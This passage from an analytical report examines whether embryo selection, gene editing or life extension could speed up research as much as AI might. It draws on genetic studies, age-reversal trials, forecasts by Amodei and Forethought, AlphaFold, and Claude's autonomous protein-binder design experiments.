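Even at Gusev's ceiling, going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about four IQ points, because each additional embryo is less likely to be the best so far. The chance is 1 in 11 for the eleventh embryo and 1 in 100 for the hundredth, and when a later embryo is the best, it usually exceeds the previous best by less.

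Couples rarely have ten healthy embryos to choose from. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on genetics research from 2016 and 2017, puts the typical number at about five. The best embryo may not survive freezing, and the next may fail to implant. With the best genetic score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos should have gained about 3 IQ points. When the analysis accounted for losses in two real groups of patients, the expected gain fell to 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other.

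### The commercial scores

Several companies, including Herasight, now sell embryo selection for traits as well as diseases. Another, Heliospect, was quietly offering predicted gains of 3 to 7 IQ points by about 2023. Whether parents get what they pay for depends on how the company tested its score. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores confused the direct effects of genes with advantages such as coming from a well-off family or ethnic group. A couple's embryos all share those advantages, so a score that relies on them is no use for choosing between embryos. Companies can avoid this problem by testing whether siblings with higher scores do better than those with lower scores.

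The developers of one commercial score have since done this with 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a British research database. Between siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on a short reasoning test, compared with 0.406 among people in general. Using 0.355 in the formula in place of the square root of h² gives a gain of 5.8 points for the best of ten embryos. The test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the results. Correcting for this raises the developers' figure to 0.456 and the gain in underlying ability to 7.4 points. The developers keep the details of their method secret for commercial reasons, so nobody outside the company can check the score itself.

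Gusev's ceiling needs the same correction. If the tests behind it were equally unreliable, a perfect score based on common variants would predict about 23 percent of underlying ability, and the best of ten embryos would gain 7.8 points. The dispute over predictors is therefore about whether choosing among ten embryos gains four points or eight. Parents will probably get less than the maximum, because most don't simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Jonathan Anomaly, who has worked in the industry, makes this point in the RiotIQ podcast interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*

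A small gain in average IQ has a larger effect at the extremes. If every child gained 6 points, about three and a half times as many people would score above 145. But selection requires IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that probably no more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use it. If one child in ten gained 6 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by about a quarter. Even if exceptional researchers did all the research, a quarter more of them would speed it up by only a quarter at first. That speedup would not begin before the mid-2040s, and it would fade as ideas got harder to find.

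### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, also thought that ordinary selection would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They expected much larger ones if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, because then selection could run for several generations before any child was born. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that quotes their paper at length, gives the procedure for this iterated embryo selection:

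1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and keep the ones with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that genetic differences among siblings give their IQs a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that a laboratory could predict all of this variation. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points, and choosing the best of a hundred would raise it by 18.8. These assumptions correspond to a genetic score that predicts half of all the variation in IQ, far more than any existing score does.

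If every round worked as well as the first, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add 115 points in five years. At Gusev's ceiling, they would add 61. The true figure would be lower in both cases, because selection uses up genetic variation. Once every embryo in the batch carries the helpful version of a variant, selection can't raise scores any further through that variant. Other helpful variants would disappear by chance whenever a few embryos became the parents of all the rest. The scores would also become less accurate. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but sit close to one that does, and the reshuffling of DNA in each generation would separate some of these pairs.

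Inbreeding is another problem. Shulman and Bostrom say that a laboratory would need either to start with many donors or to use much of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants. The children would then be more closely related to each other than to the parents who raised them, which might put parents off. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of $1 million to $100 million for the cost of a first set of embryos, although one set could serve many families.

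Iterated selection is a fast feedback loop in one sense, since each round takes six months, but the embryos don't help improve the method. Every round relies on the same score, made by the same unenhanced scientists, and the resulting children can't work on a better one until they grow up. Ten generations in a dish therefore count as only one cycle of the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires.

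### Editing hundreds of variants

Embryo selection can only choose among the combinations of variants that the parents produce, whereas editing could insert the helpful version of each variant. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing start-up who writes as GeneSmith, estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above its parents' average, while one embryo with 500 edits would be about 50 points above it.

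Scientists can't make 500 edits in an embryo today. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children born from edited embryos. He used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientists have about a day to edit an embryo this way. GeneSmith thinks five edits is roughly the limit, because a cell can repair its DNA only so fast and dies if it holds too many editing molecules.

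GeneSmith proposes editing stem cells instead. A laboratory would make a few edits, let the cells multiply, read their DNA, discard the damaged ones and repeat. The hard part is turning the edited cells into a child, because stem cells grown in a dish normally lose the ability to form a whole organism. In 2023 the biologist Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported a way to restore this ability by altering one of the proteins used to make stem cells. Embryos from one line of mouse cells made this way led to live births 90 percent of the time. Human cells made the same way show many of the right chemical markers and can join an early mouse embryo. When GeneSmith wrote, nobody had tried to make a monkey from such cells, partly because Velychko couldn't raise the $4 million it would cost.

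GeneSmith and a colleague calculated the 50-point estimate from a published study of genes and test scores, by adding up the effects of changing the 500 variants with the largest estimated effects. They allowed for it often being unclear which of several neighbouring variants is responsible. They also adjusted upwards because the UK Biobank's test is unreliable, and accounted for people tending to have children with partners of similar intelligence.

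Within weeks they had to correct the essay. They had misread the units in a study of lifespan, and fixing that cut the predicted gain in life expectancy to a third of the original figure. Better software for locating the responsible variants also lowered the predicted benefits for disease. A critic then found two errors in the IQ calculation that together had inflated the predicted gain by about half, and they accepted both corrections. After these corrections and some other updates, GeneSmith's estimate for 500 edits rose to about 85 IQ points.

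The estimate's exact numbers aren't reliable, because it can lose a third of its value and still end up higher than before. But it does show that common variants hold much unused potential if their effects simply add up. An 85-point gain would give a child of average parents an IQ of 185, a level that about 60 people now alive would be expected to reach.

### What is still missing

Iterated selection requires making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which is the main technical obstacle according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. It cites a median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that the first child from such cells will be born by 2033. Producing one child would be easier than making the process reliable enough to run ten times in a row on the same cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that the full method may take decades and warns against assuming that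 someone will complete it. People expected human cloning long ago, for example, but as far as anyone knows, it has never happened.

According to GeneSmith, the record in early 2025 was about ten gene edits in the same cells, and the plan requires fifty times as many. Each edit could change the wrong piece of DNA. Reading the cells' DNA between rounds would catch many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal harm from the intended edits, which might appear only years after birth.

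The law is also a barrier. In early 2025, a clause in the annual US budget stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to edit embryos that would become children. GeneSmith counted more than a dozen countries without a ban and five others, including Italy and the United Arab Emirates, whose bans allowed exceptions, mostly for health. A company could therefore start in one of these countries, though probably by editing a single gene to prevent a serious inherited disease.

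Public opinion may be easier to change. In surveys collected on the EA Forum, 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply.

### Whether the predicted gains would appear

All these estimates assume that the effects of genetic variants add up. If two variants each raise IQ by a fifth of a point, a child with both gains two fifths. This assumption works reasonably well for ordinary people, but about 95 percent of people have IQs between 70 and 130, so there is very little data on what happens at 185. Combinations of variants that have never occurred together might cancel out or do harm.

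GeneSmith's best reply is that breeders have increased chickens' weight by about 40 standard deviations over that of their wild ancestors, mostly by collecting existing variants in the same birds. The same change in human height would produce people 14 feet tall. The chickens are good evidence that additive effects can continue far outside the natural range. But the breeders weighed the birds in every generation and could drop a line that stopped improving, while a laboratory that selects embryos sees only their genetic scores. If the scores stopped tracking intelligence after the third round of selection, nobody would find out until the children were old enough to test.

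Modern chickens aren't especially healthy either, which GeneSmith attributes to breeders selecting for meat. Side effects are hard to rule out in people. A variant of the gene ERAP2 became much more common in Denmark within about a century because it protected people against the plague, and it now raises the risk of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. Editing it out would make the next plague more dangerous. Most of the evidence on intelligence is more reassuring. Children with higher values of the commercial score had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and fewer psychotic-like symptoms, and GeneSmith reports that the genetic risks of different diseases are mostly unrelated or slightly helpful to one another. However, these findings come from people with ordinary genomes, and hundreds of edits would produce a genome unlike theirs.

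More fundamentally, Gusev worries that geneticists don't understand what the genetic scores measure. He cites a UK Biobank analysis that compared a variant's effect on a person's test score when the person carries it with its association with that score when only the parents carry it. The two had a correlation of −0.59, though one would expect them to agree. Gusev thinks this shows that some unknown source of confounding is distorting the genetic scores, perhaps over several generations. He doesn't take it to mean that the same genes help the child but make for a worse home.

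The comparison of siblings partly answers his objection. The commercial score kept almost nine tenths of its strength within families, so most of what it predicts there can't come from the home. That is enough for a single round of selection, which works even if a variant is only a marker, because the embryo also inherits the nearby variant that has the effect. But if an editor changes only the marker, the child's intelligence doesn't change, and one of the 500 edits is wasted.

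### Twenty years to grow up

Suppose the forecast for eggs and sperm from stem cells proves right, a laboratory begins ten rounds of selection the same year, no round fails, and a government allows it to implant the embryos without a long safety trial. Suppose also that the children start doing research at 20, which is early even for very gifted people.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2033 | The first child from stem-cell eggs or sperm is born |
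| 2038 | The laboratory finishes ten rounds of selection |
| 2039 | The first enhanced children are born |
| 2059 | They begin research |
| 2064 | They have a better method and use it |
| 2065 | The second enhanced generation is born |
| 2085 | The second generation begins research |

Editing might begin sooner, since it doesn't depend on making eggs or sperm. But children edited in 2030 wouldn't turn 20 until 2050. Erdil's cautious median date for full automation by AI is 2040, ten years before that and nineteen years before the first date for research in the table. GeneSmith, who has reason to be optimistic about genetics, thinks it more likely than not that AI will have taken over the world before the first such children grow up, and presents the work mainly as a backup in case AI is delayed.

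The loop passes the feedback test, since enhanced geneticists could improve the method, but its cycles are long. A full cycle in the table takes 26 years, including 20 for childhood and education. If the enhanced scientists did their own five years of work in one, the next cycle would still take 22 years. Only Pearce's adult editing would avoid the 20-year wait, but it has the least evidence of any version.

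It is harder to say whether the gains would shrink with each generation. Editors would use the variants with the largest effects first, leaving later generations to rely on smaller ones or invent new ones. But people far more intelligent than today's geneticists might find improvements that nobody has thought of. If each generation were ten times as productive as the last, which is a generous assumption, and a new generation came every 26 years, productivity would grow by about 9 percent a year. That is exceptionally fast for a modern economy, but it is steady exponential growth, and it would start in 2059.

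Even that assumes enhanced people do all the research. A first group of 1,000, each doing the work of ten, would add the equivalent of 10,000 scientists to the several million already working. This count may understate what the group could do, since a few people of unprecedented ability might solve problems that no number of ordinary researchers could. If so, the first generation could matter a great deal even without a second round of enhancement, provided the problems were still unsolved when its members finished school.

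## Longer lives and the number of researchers

Medicine that slowed ageing would work on researchers who are already trained, so there would be no wait for enhanced children to grow up. It could keep these researchers at work for decades longer, but it wouldn't make them cleverer than they were at their best.

Curing individual diseases would do much less. In rich countries, most people who start a career live to retire, so curing everything that kills people before 65 would probably add only a couple of years to the average forty-year career. Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing itself to greatly increase the number of researchers.

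### Escape velocity and the "Methuselarity"

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per year. Suppose a woman of 65 can expect 18 more years. If medical progress adds three months every year, her remaining time still shrinks, but more slowly. If it adds fourteen months, she has slightly longer left on each birthday than on the one before. Progress so far has been much slower than that. An American aged 65 could expect about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, a gain of roughly three weeks per year.

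The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who did most to popularise the idea, calls it similar to the singularity "though subtly different" in Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009). He refers to his threshold as the Methuselarity.

De Grey thinks of ageing as many kinds of damage, which researchers will learn to repair a few at a time. Suppose the damage builds up steadily and kills people at 80. If medicine can repair half of it by the time someone reaches 80, the other half won't kill that person until 160. Researchers then have 80 years to halve the unrepairable part again, which postpones death to 320, and the next halving can take 160 years. Each improvement can take longer than the last, whereas in an intelligence explosion each comes sooner. People could therefore pass the Methuselarity while research was slowing down.

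De Grey didn't expect longer lives to cause a singularity in the strong sense either. Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity* quotes him as saying that only fully autonomous, self-improving computer systems could produce one, because otherwise human intelligence remains part of the loop and "limits (drastically!)" its speed. He doubted that such systems were possible. Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* quotes the futurist Michael Anissimov, who found it very plausible that people will live to 300 but thought this had very little to do with the singularity.

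### What longer careers add

Longer lives could still speed up research indirectly, by increasing the number of researchers. Suppose 1,000 people enter a field every year and each works for 40 years. The field then has 40,000 researchers. If a new treatment lets everyone work for 80 years, the number doubles to 80,000 over the next 40 years. During that time, 1,000 people still enter each year but nobody retires, so the field grows by 2.5 percent in the first year and by about 1.3 percent in the fortieth. After that, people start retiring again and growth stops.

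If nobody ever retired, the field would go on adding 1,000 people a year. It would have 120,000 researchers after 80 years and 160,000 after 120, but the growth rate would keep falling, because 1,000 would be a shrinking share of the total.

The same is true of the whole population. About 130 million babies are born each year into a world of a little over 8 billion people. If people stopped dying and the number of births stayed the same, the population would grow by about 1.6 percent in the first year, 0.9 percent a year after half a century, and 0.6 percent a year after a century. In the 1960s, it grew by 2 percent a year despite deaths.

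The number of births may well change. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reports 1.7 children per woman in high-income countries and 1.4 in Japan. At 1.4, each generation is about 0.7 times the size of the one before. Even if nobody died, all later generations together would be only a little over twice the size of the present one. Nobody knows whether people who stayed fertile for a century would choose to have more children.

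### When population growth did feed on itself

Population growth has produced faster and faster progress before, over a very long time. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this acceleration over most of human history with two assumptions. First, each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists, twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. Second, technology limits population, because better farming feeds more people. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

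This is the halving series from the start of the report, with people in place of machines. It fits the data fairly well. In Kremer's figures, the population grew by about 0.0003 percent a year a million years ago, when it was 125,000, and by about 2 percent a year in 1960, when it was 3 billion. The theory also fits the history of societies that had no contact with one another, since those that began with more people went on to develop technology faster. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the population curve and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026.

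The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The loop had broken in the second half of the twentieth century because people had fewer children once they became rich enough, which Kremer's fuller model allows for. Medicine had helped cause the peak in population growth in the 1960s by saving children, who grew up and had children of their own. Keeping people alive after they have had their children doesn't compound in this way, so longer lives would not restart Kremer's loop unless they also raised the number of births.

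### More researchers and still slower growth

Kremer's simple model also overstates how much large populations speed up technological progress today, because it assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. His more general version drops that assumption and uses Charles Jones's ideas equation.

The equation shows how much it would help if researchers had longer careers. The table is for a field that improves by 1 percent a year at first and has a constant number of new entrants. It uses Jones's value of 3 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

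| Years after the treatment arrives | Yearly growth with 40-year careers | With 80-year careers | If nobody retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| 200 | 0.14% | 0.16% | 0.27% |

Progress slows in every column, but longer careers delay the slowdown. After 200 years, the field with no retirement has 2.8 times as much knowledge as it started with, compared with 1.9 times for the field with ordinary careers. But doubling the workforce once has a limited effect. With β at 3, it eventually leaves the world with about 26 percent more knowledge than it would otherwise have had.

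Actual growth has slowed less than this because the number of researchers has kept rising, and little of that increase came from population growth. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of American economic growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from more education, a larger share of people doing research, and employers getting better at matching people to jobs. Jones also suggests that the world could find "new Einsteins" among talented people who never got the chance to do research, for example in China and India, or among women. That could add researchers faster than delaying retirement would.

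Longer lives look most valuable if the population is about to shrink. In Jones's 2022 model, if the population falls by 1 percent a year, living standards level off at about 60 to 90 percent above today's, because the supply of people who have ideas runs out. A constant population keeps having ideas forever, though more and more slowly. A world with few births and no deaths would eventually have a roughly constant population, so ending ageing could prevent permanent stagnation, a large benefit but far short of a singularity.

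### Experience and new ideas

A count of researchers leaves out what they learn over a long career. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), the economist Benjamin Jones found that Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best-known work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, likely in part because they had more to learn first. Long training makes extra working years more valuable. Someone who starts original work at 35 and retires at 65 has 30 productive years, while working until 105 would give them 70. A treatment that also kept older brains as quick as young ones would add to this gain, but it wouldn't make anyone quicker than a healthy young researcher.

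On the other hand, established researchers may keep new ideas out. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. They compared each field with similar ones whose leading figure was still alive. After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, and other people published about 8 percent more on average. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader while he or she was alive.

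If leaders stayed for eighty years instead of forty, such openings would come half as often. But the study is about a few exceptionally powerful people, and it doesn't suggest that fields would gain from losing ordinary researchers. Universities and funders could also make leaders give up control of journals and grants without making them stop work. It's hard to say whether experience or entrenchment would matter more. Even if experience doubled everyone's productivity, it would have the same limited effect as doubling the workforce.

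### Trials of age reversal in 2026

The arithmetic so far assumes that a treatment exists. The closest thing to one in human trials is partial reprogramming, which is meant to make old cells behave like young ones. The biologist Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to turn adult cells back into cells similar to embryonic ones. A patient's eye or liver would stop working if its cells lost their specialized functions, so partial reprogramming switches on only some of the genes, and only for a limited time. In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard reported that three of the genes restored lost vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

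Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, has turned this into a treatment called ER-100. In January, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for human trials (Life Biosciences, 2026). National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes the first injection, which a doctor in Glendale, California, gave in April to a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. A harmless virus carries the three genes into cells at the back of the eye. The genes switch on when the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, and off when he stops.

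*Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported the first results, from three glaucoma patients, in October. According to Life Biosciences' *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration*, none had a serious side effect in the first 56 days, and two could detect fainter lights than before at 28 percent or more of the points in a standard eye test. The company has since moved on to a dose three times as large. The results are encouraging about safety, at least over eight weeks, but they are weak evidence of better sight, because the trial has no untreated comparison group and people often do better on this test with practice. DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) adds that the trial will include at most 18 people and that nobody knows how long the improvements will last.

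The trial is also not designed to test whether anyone lives longer. The company's chief scientist told Ledford (*World-first*, 2026) that the company is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now. The eye is small and enclosed, and a mistake there is unlikely to kill the patient. Treating the whole body would require reaching far more cells, and researchers worry that reprogramming could make some of them cancerous.

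Another approach is to measure ageing directly. Ageing clocks estimate a person's biological age, for example from the levels of many proteins in the blood. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, reports that six such clocks gave younger biological ages in a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The drug may slow ageing, or treating a serious illness may make a patient's blood look healthier, and the trial can't easily separate the two. Testing whether healthy people live longer on the drug would take decades.

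### Forecasts that start with AI

The boldest forecasts of longer life rely on AI to get around these delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 as a result. As evidence, he notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and that some drugs already lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50 percent. He thinks the most important thing still missing may be a measure of ageing that improves only when ageing slows. Once people live to 150, he says, they may reach escape velocity, though there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

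*The personal implications of AGI realism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the predicted doubling merely extrapolates from the past rise in life expectancy. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with the last century, because much of that rise came from preventing child deaths, as Amodei acknowledges, and medicine can't repeat that gain. The rat drugs are better evidence, but drugs that work in rats often fail in people.

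Ray Kurzweil also expects AI to come first. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter with the same title as Amodei's essay, reports that he expects AI that can do everything a person can in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He expects the most health-conscious people to reach escape velocity around 2030, helped by AI that finds and tests new treatments. Kurzweil rated his own past forecasts as 86 percent accurate, but the chapter notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

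If either of them is right, longer careers will arrive too late to speed up research much. In the first year after people stopped retiring, the world would gain about one extra researcher for every forty it already had. By then, the AI that Amodei describes would be running as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

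## How general AI would take over biological research

An AI that can do any researcher's work can do a biologist's. Most forecasts in which AI leads a singularity and medicine follows rest on this point. The full argument has three premises:

1. AI will be able to do essentially any intellectual work that a skilled researcher can, including a biologist's.
2. Its owners will be able to make many copies and run them faster than people think.
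3. What mainly limits biology is a shortage of skilled thinking.

If all three are true, progress in AI soon leads to progress in biology. Medicine has no comparable effect on AI, because it helps AI research only by keeping people healthy or making them more capable. Those improvements take decades to make much difference, and they stop mattering to AI research once machines do that research.

AGI could, by definition, do biological research. But the AI that starts an intelligence explosion may be capable only of AI research. It would then need biological data, either to learn biology itself or to train a successor that could do the work.

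The claim that AI researchers could be copied in large numbers is easier to defend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimated that the number of AI systems running at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running such a system was falling tenfold a year and the supply of chips was growing 2.5-fold. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. Retraining a physicist as a biologist takes years, whereas a company could move a million copies of an AI from one field to another by changing their instructions. The company might not want to, though, because a chip being used for biology can't be used for AI research at the same time, and early in an intelligence explosion the AI research might be worth more.

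Many biologists dispute the premise that a shortage of thinking limits biological research. They say the field lacks experiments and good data. If they are right, AI will speed up biology less than AI enthusiasts expect. Biology still wouldn't be a better candidate for starting a singularity, because genetically enhanced or long-lived biologists would have to wait for the same experiments.

### Amodei's virtual biologist

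Dario Amodei defends the contested premise at length in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrowing an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so one that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei similarly asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the returns to intelligence.

He rejects the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the view that AI would add very little because data and society limit progress. In biology, he thinks the main limits are slow experiments, a lack of clean data, the complexity of living things and, at a later stage, the rules for human trials. He expects AI to overcome many of these limits eventually, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

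Amodei describes an AI that would act as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do". It would choose research questions, design experiments, and have robots or people carry them out, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would also invent new methods. Sceptics often object that AI can analyse biologists' data but can't produce more of it, and Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind.

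His argument depends mostly on new methods. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR is his favourite example. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and he gives three reasons.

A tiny number of people make the major discoveries in biology, and often the same people make several. Amodei takes this as a sign of skill, since discoveries made by luck would be spread among more people. But a scientist with one major discovery also gets more money, better equipment and first choice of students, and these advantages explain some of the repeat successes.

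Amodei also argues that many discoveries came years later than they could have. One of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. This example is weaker than it looks, because the necessary data didn't exist for much of the first 18 years. In 1987, researchers saw only some odd repeated DNA. Around 2005, after laboratories had sequenced many more genomes, others noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that it was part of an immune system, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Smarter scientists might have saved most of those last five years. His other example is mRNA vaccines, whose inventor struggled for years to get support. In that case the talent already existed, but other scientists didn't back it.

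The remaining reason is that successful projects were often cheap, or began as afterthoughts that few people thought promising. Nobody keeps a list of similar projects that failed, so it's hard to know how strong this evidence is. Still, a large number of tireless virtual biologists would be especially well suited to looking for neglected ideas.

Amodei adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once. He fits 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 by expecting ten such discoveries a year instead of one. He is open to 1,000 years' progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one, because experiments would still limit the pace, since some have to wait for the results of others.

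### Does thinking take enough of the time?

Blekhman objects in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that thinking takes up little of a project's time. Researchers spend the rest winning grants, getting approvals, breeding mice, growing cells and repeating failed experiments. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses takes 5 percent of the time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by just under 5 percent. As in AI research, a tenfold speedup is possible only if AI takes over at least 90 percent of the work.

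The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, but it is probably closer to the truth than 90 percent for most laboratory work. But the calculation assumes that the laboratory does the same project with or without AI, while Amodei's claim is largely about choosing better projects. Suppose a laboratory picks ideas that have a one in thirty chance of working, and an AI finds it ideas with a one in three chance. The laboratory then makes ten times as many discoveries with the same number of mice in the same number of years. We would need evidence to know whether AI can choose that well.

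Money can also shorten some of the delays. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It achieved this mostly by building its own animal facility, arranging approvals in advance and keeping vets on standby. Blekhman argues that AI contributed little to the speed. But a virtual biologist that could run a whole laboratory would presumably make the same arrangements.

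### Forethought's century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar number by a different method. It concludes that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in under ten years.

The calculation uses a version of the ideas equation. In a rough version, research effort grows 4 percent a year and so multiplies about fiftyfold in a century. To make the same progress in a decade, researchers need ten times the effort at every stage, and so about 500 times today's effort by the end. Forethought's own estimate is 600 times or more, which it raises to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches the human total. That multiplies it about ten million times, which is a thousand times the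 requirement.

The margin is less reassuring than it sounds because the calculation assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If experiments are a weak link, in Jones and Tonetti's sense, ten million times as much thinking achieves little more than a hundred times as much. Forethought replies that AI could get more out of existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the rest. People and robots could then run many more experiments in parallel. These suggestions are sensible, but nobody has measured how many experiments they would save, so the tenfold allowance is a guess.

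The two forecasts also differ in scope, since Amodei's is about biology and Forethought's is an average over all technology. Forethought expects mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up the most and drug development to lag. It says there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine made none, so someone could accept its conclusion and reject Amodei's.

### What AlphaFold solved

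AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the usual example of AI transforming biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids, usually within minutes. DeepMind has used AlphaFold to predict more than 200 million structures, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

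Predicting protein structures suited AI unusually well, for reasons roserao gives in the blog post *Why is AI for Biology so difficult?* The question was precise, and biologists had one large, consistent database of answers, the Protein Data Bank, which they had been filling since 1971. Developers could also measure their progress in a contest, held every two years since 1994, to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Most biological questions lack these advantages. For example, "How do proteins interact in a cell?" has no single answer, and the relevant measurements may be a handful of numbers from laboratories that used different techniques.

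AlphaFold was quick because other people had already done the slow part, the roughly fifty years of experiments it learned from. Few other areas of biology have a comparable collection of data.

According to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), AlphaFold usually predicts one shape for a protein, although real proteins change shape with temperature and with whatever is attached to them. Even confident predictions can get details wrong, so researchers treat them as very good hypotheses and check the important ones.

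Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and was one of the two laureates, has described the achievement as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The figure is roughly 200 million structures multiplied by five years each. Knowing more structures left most other problems in biology unsolved, so the field advanced by far less than a billion years. Forecasts that measure progress in researcher-years could overstate it for the same reason.

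### Claude's protein designs

A virtual biologist would have to run whole projects, not just predict a shape. Two experiments in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) are closer to whole projects.

In the larger one, Claude designed binders, which are small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the technical report, describes the procedure. Anthropic's staff chose 16 targets and gave Claude a budget for cloud computing and about 16,000 words of instructions on how experts run such a project. The instructions didn't specify where on any target a binder should attach. Claude read about each target, chose a site, installed and ran open-source protein-design models, and improved the most promising results.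 After 24 to 48 hours it submitted 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how Claude had ranked them.

| Who designed the binders | Share that bound |
|---|---|
| Typical projects today | 10–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
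| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% |

One target clumped together and gave no usable results. For the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and Claude had at least one that bound for 14 of them. For a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition, and its best design bound about eleven times as tightly as the competition's winner. None of its 90 designs for a smooth bacterial protein bound.

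The comparison with human designers is rough, because no team of people worked on the same targets with the same tools and budget. People also supplied some of the expertise. They wrote the 16,000 words and revised them over several trial runs until Claude could keep a project going for two days.

Even so, the experiment is the best evidence for Amodei's premise, especially when compared with early projects, which had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any binders. If each design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a laboratory must test about 46,000 to be 99 percent sure of finding at least one binder. If the chance is 27 percent, it needs 15. Better prediction has replaced thousands of experiments. Most of that gain came from specialised design models that existed before Claude used them, and Claude then roughly doubled the success rate.

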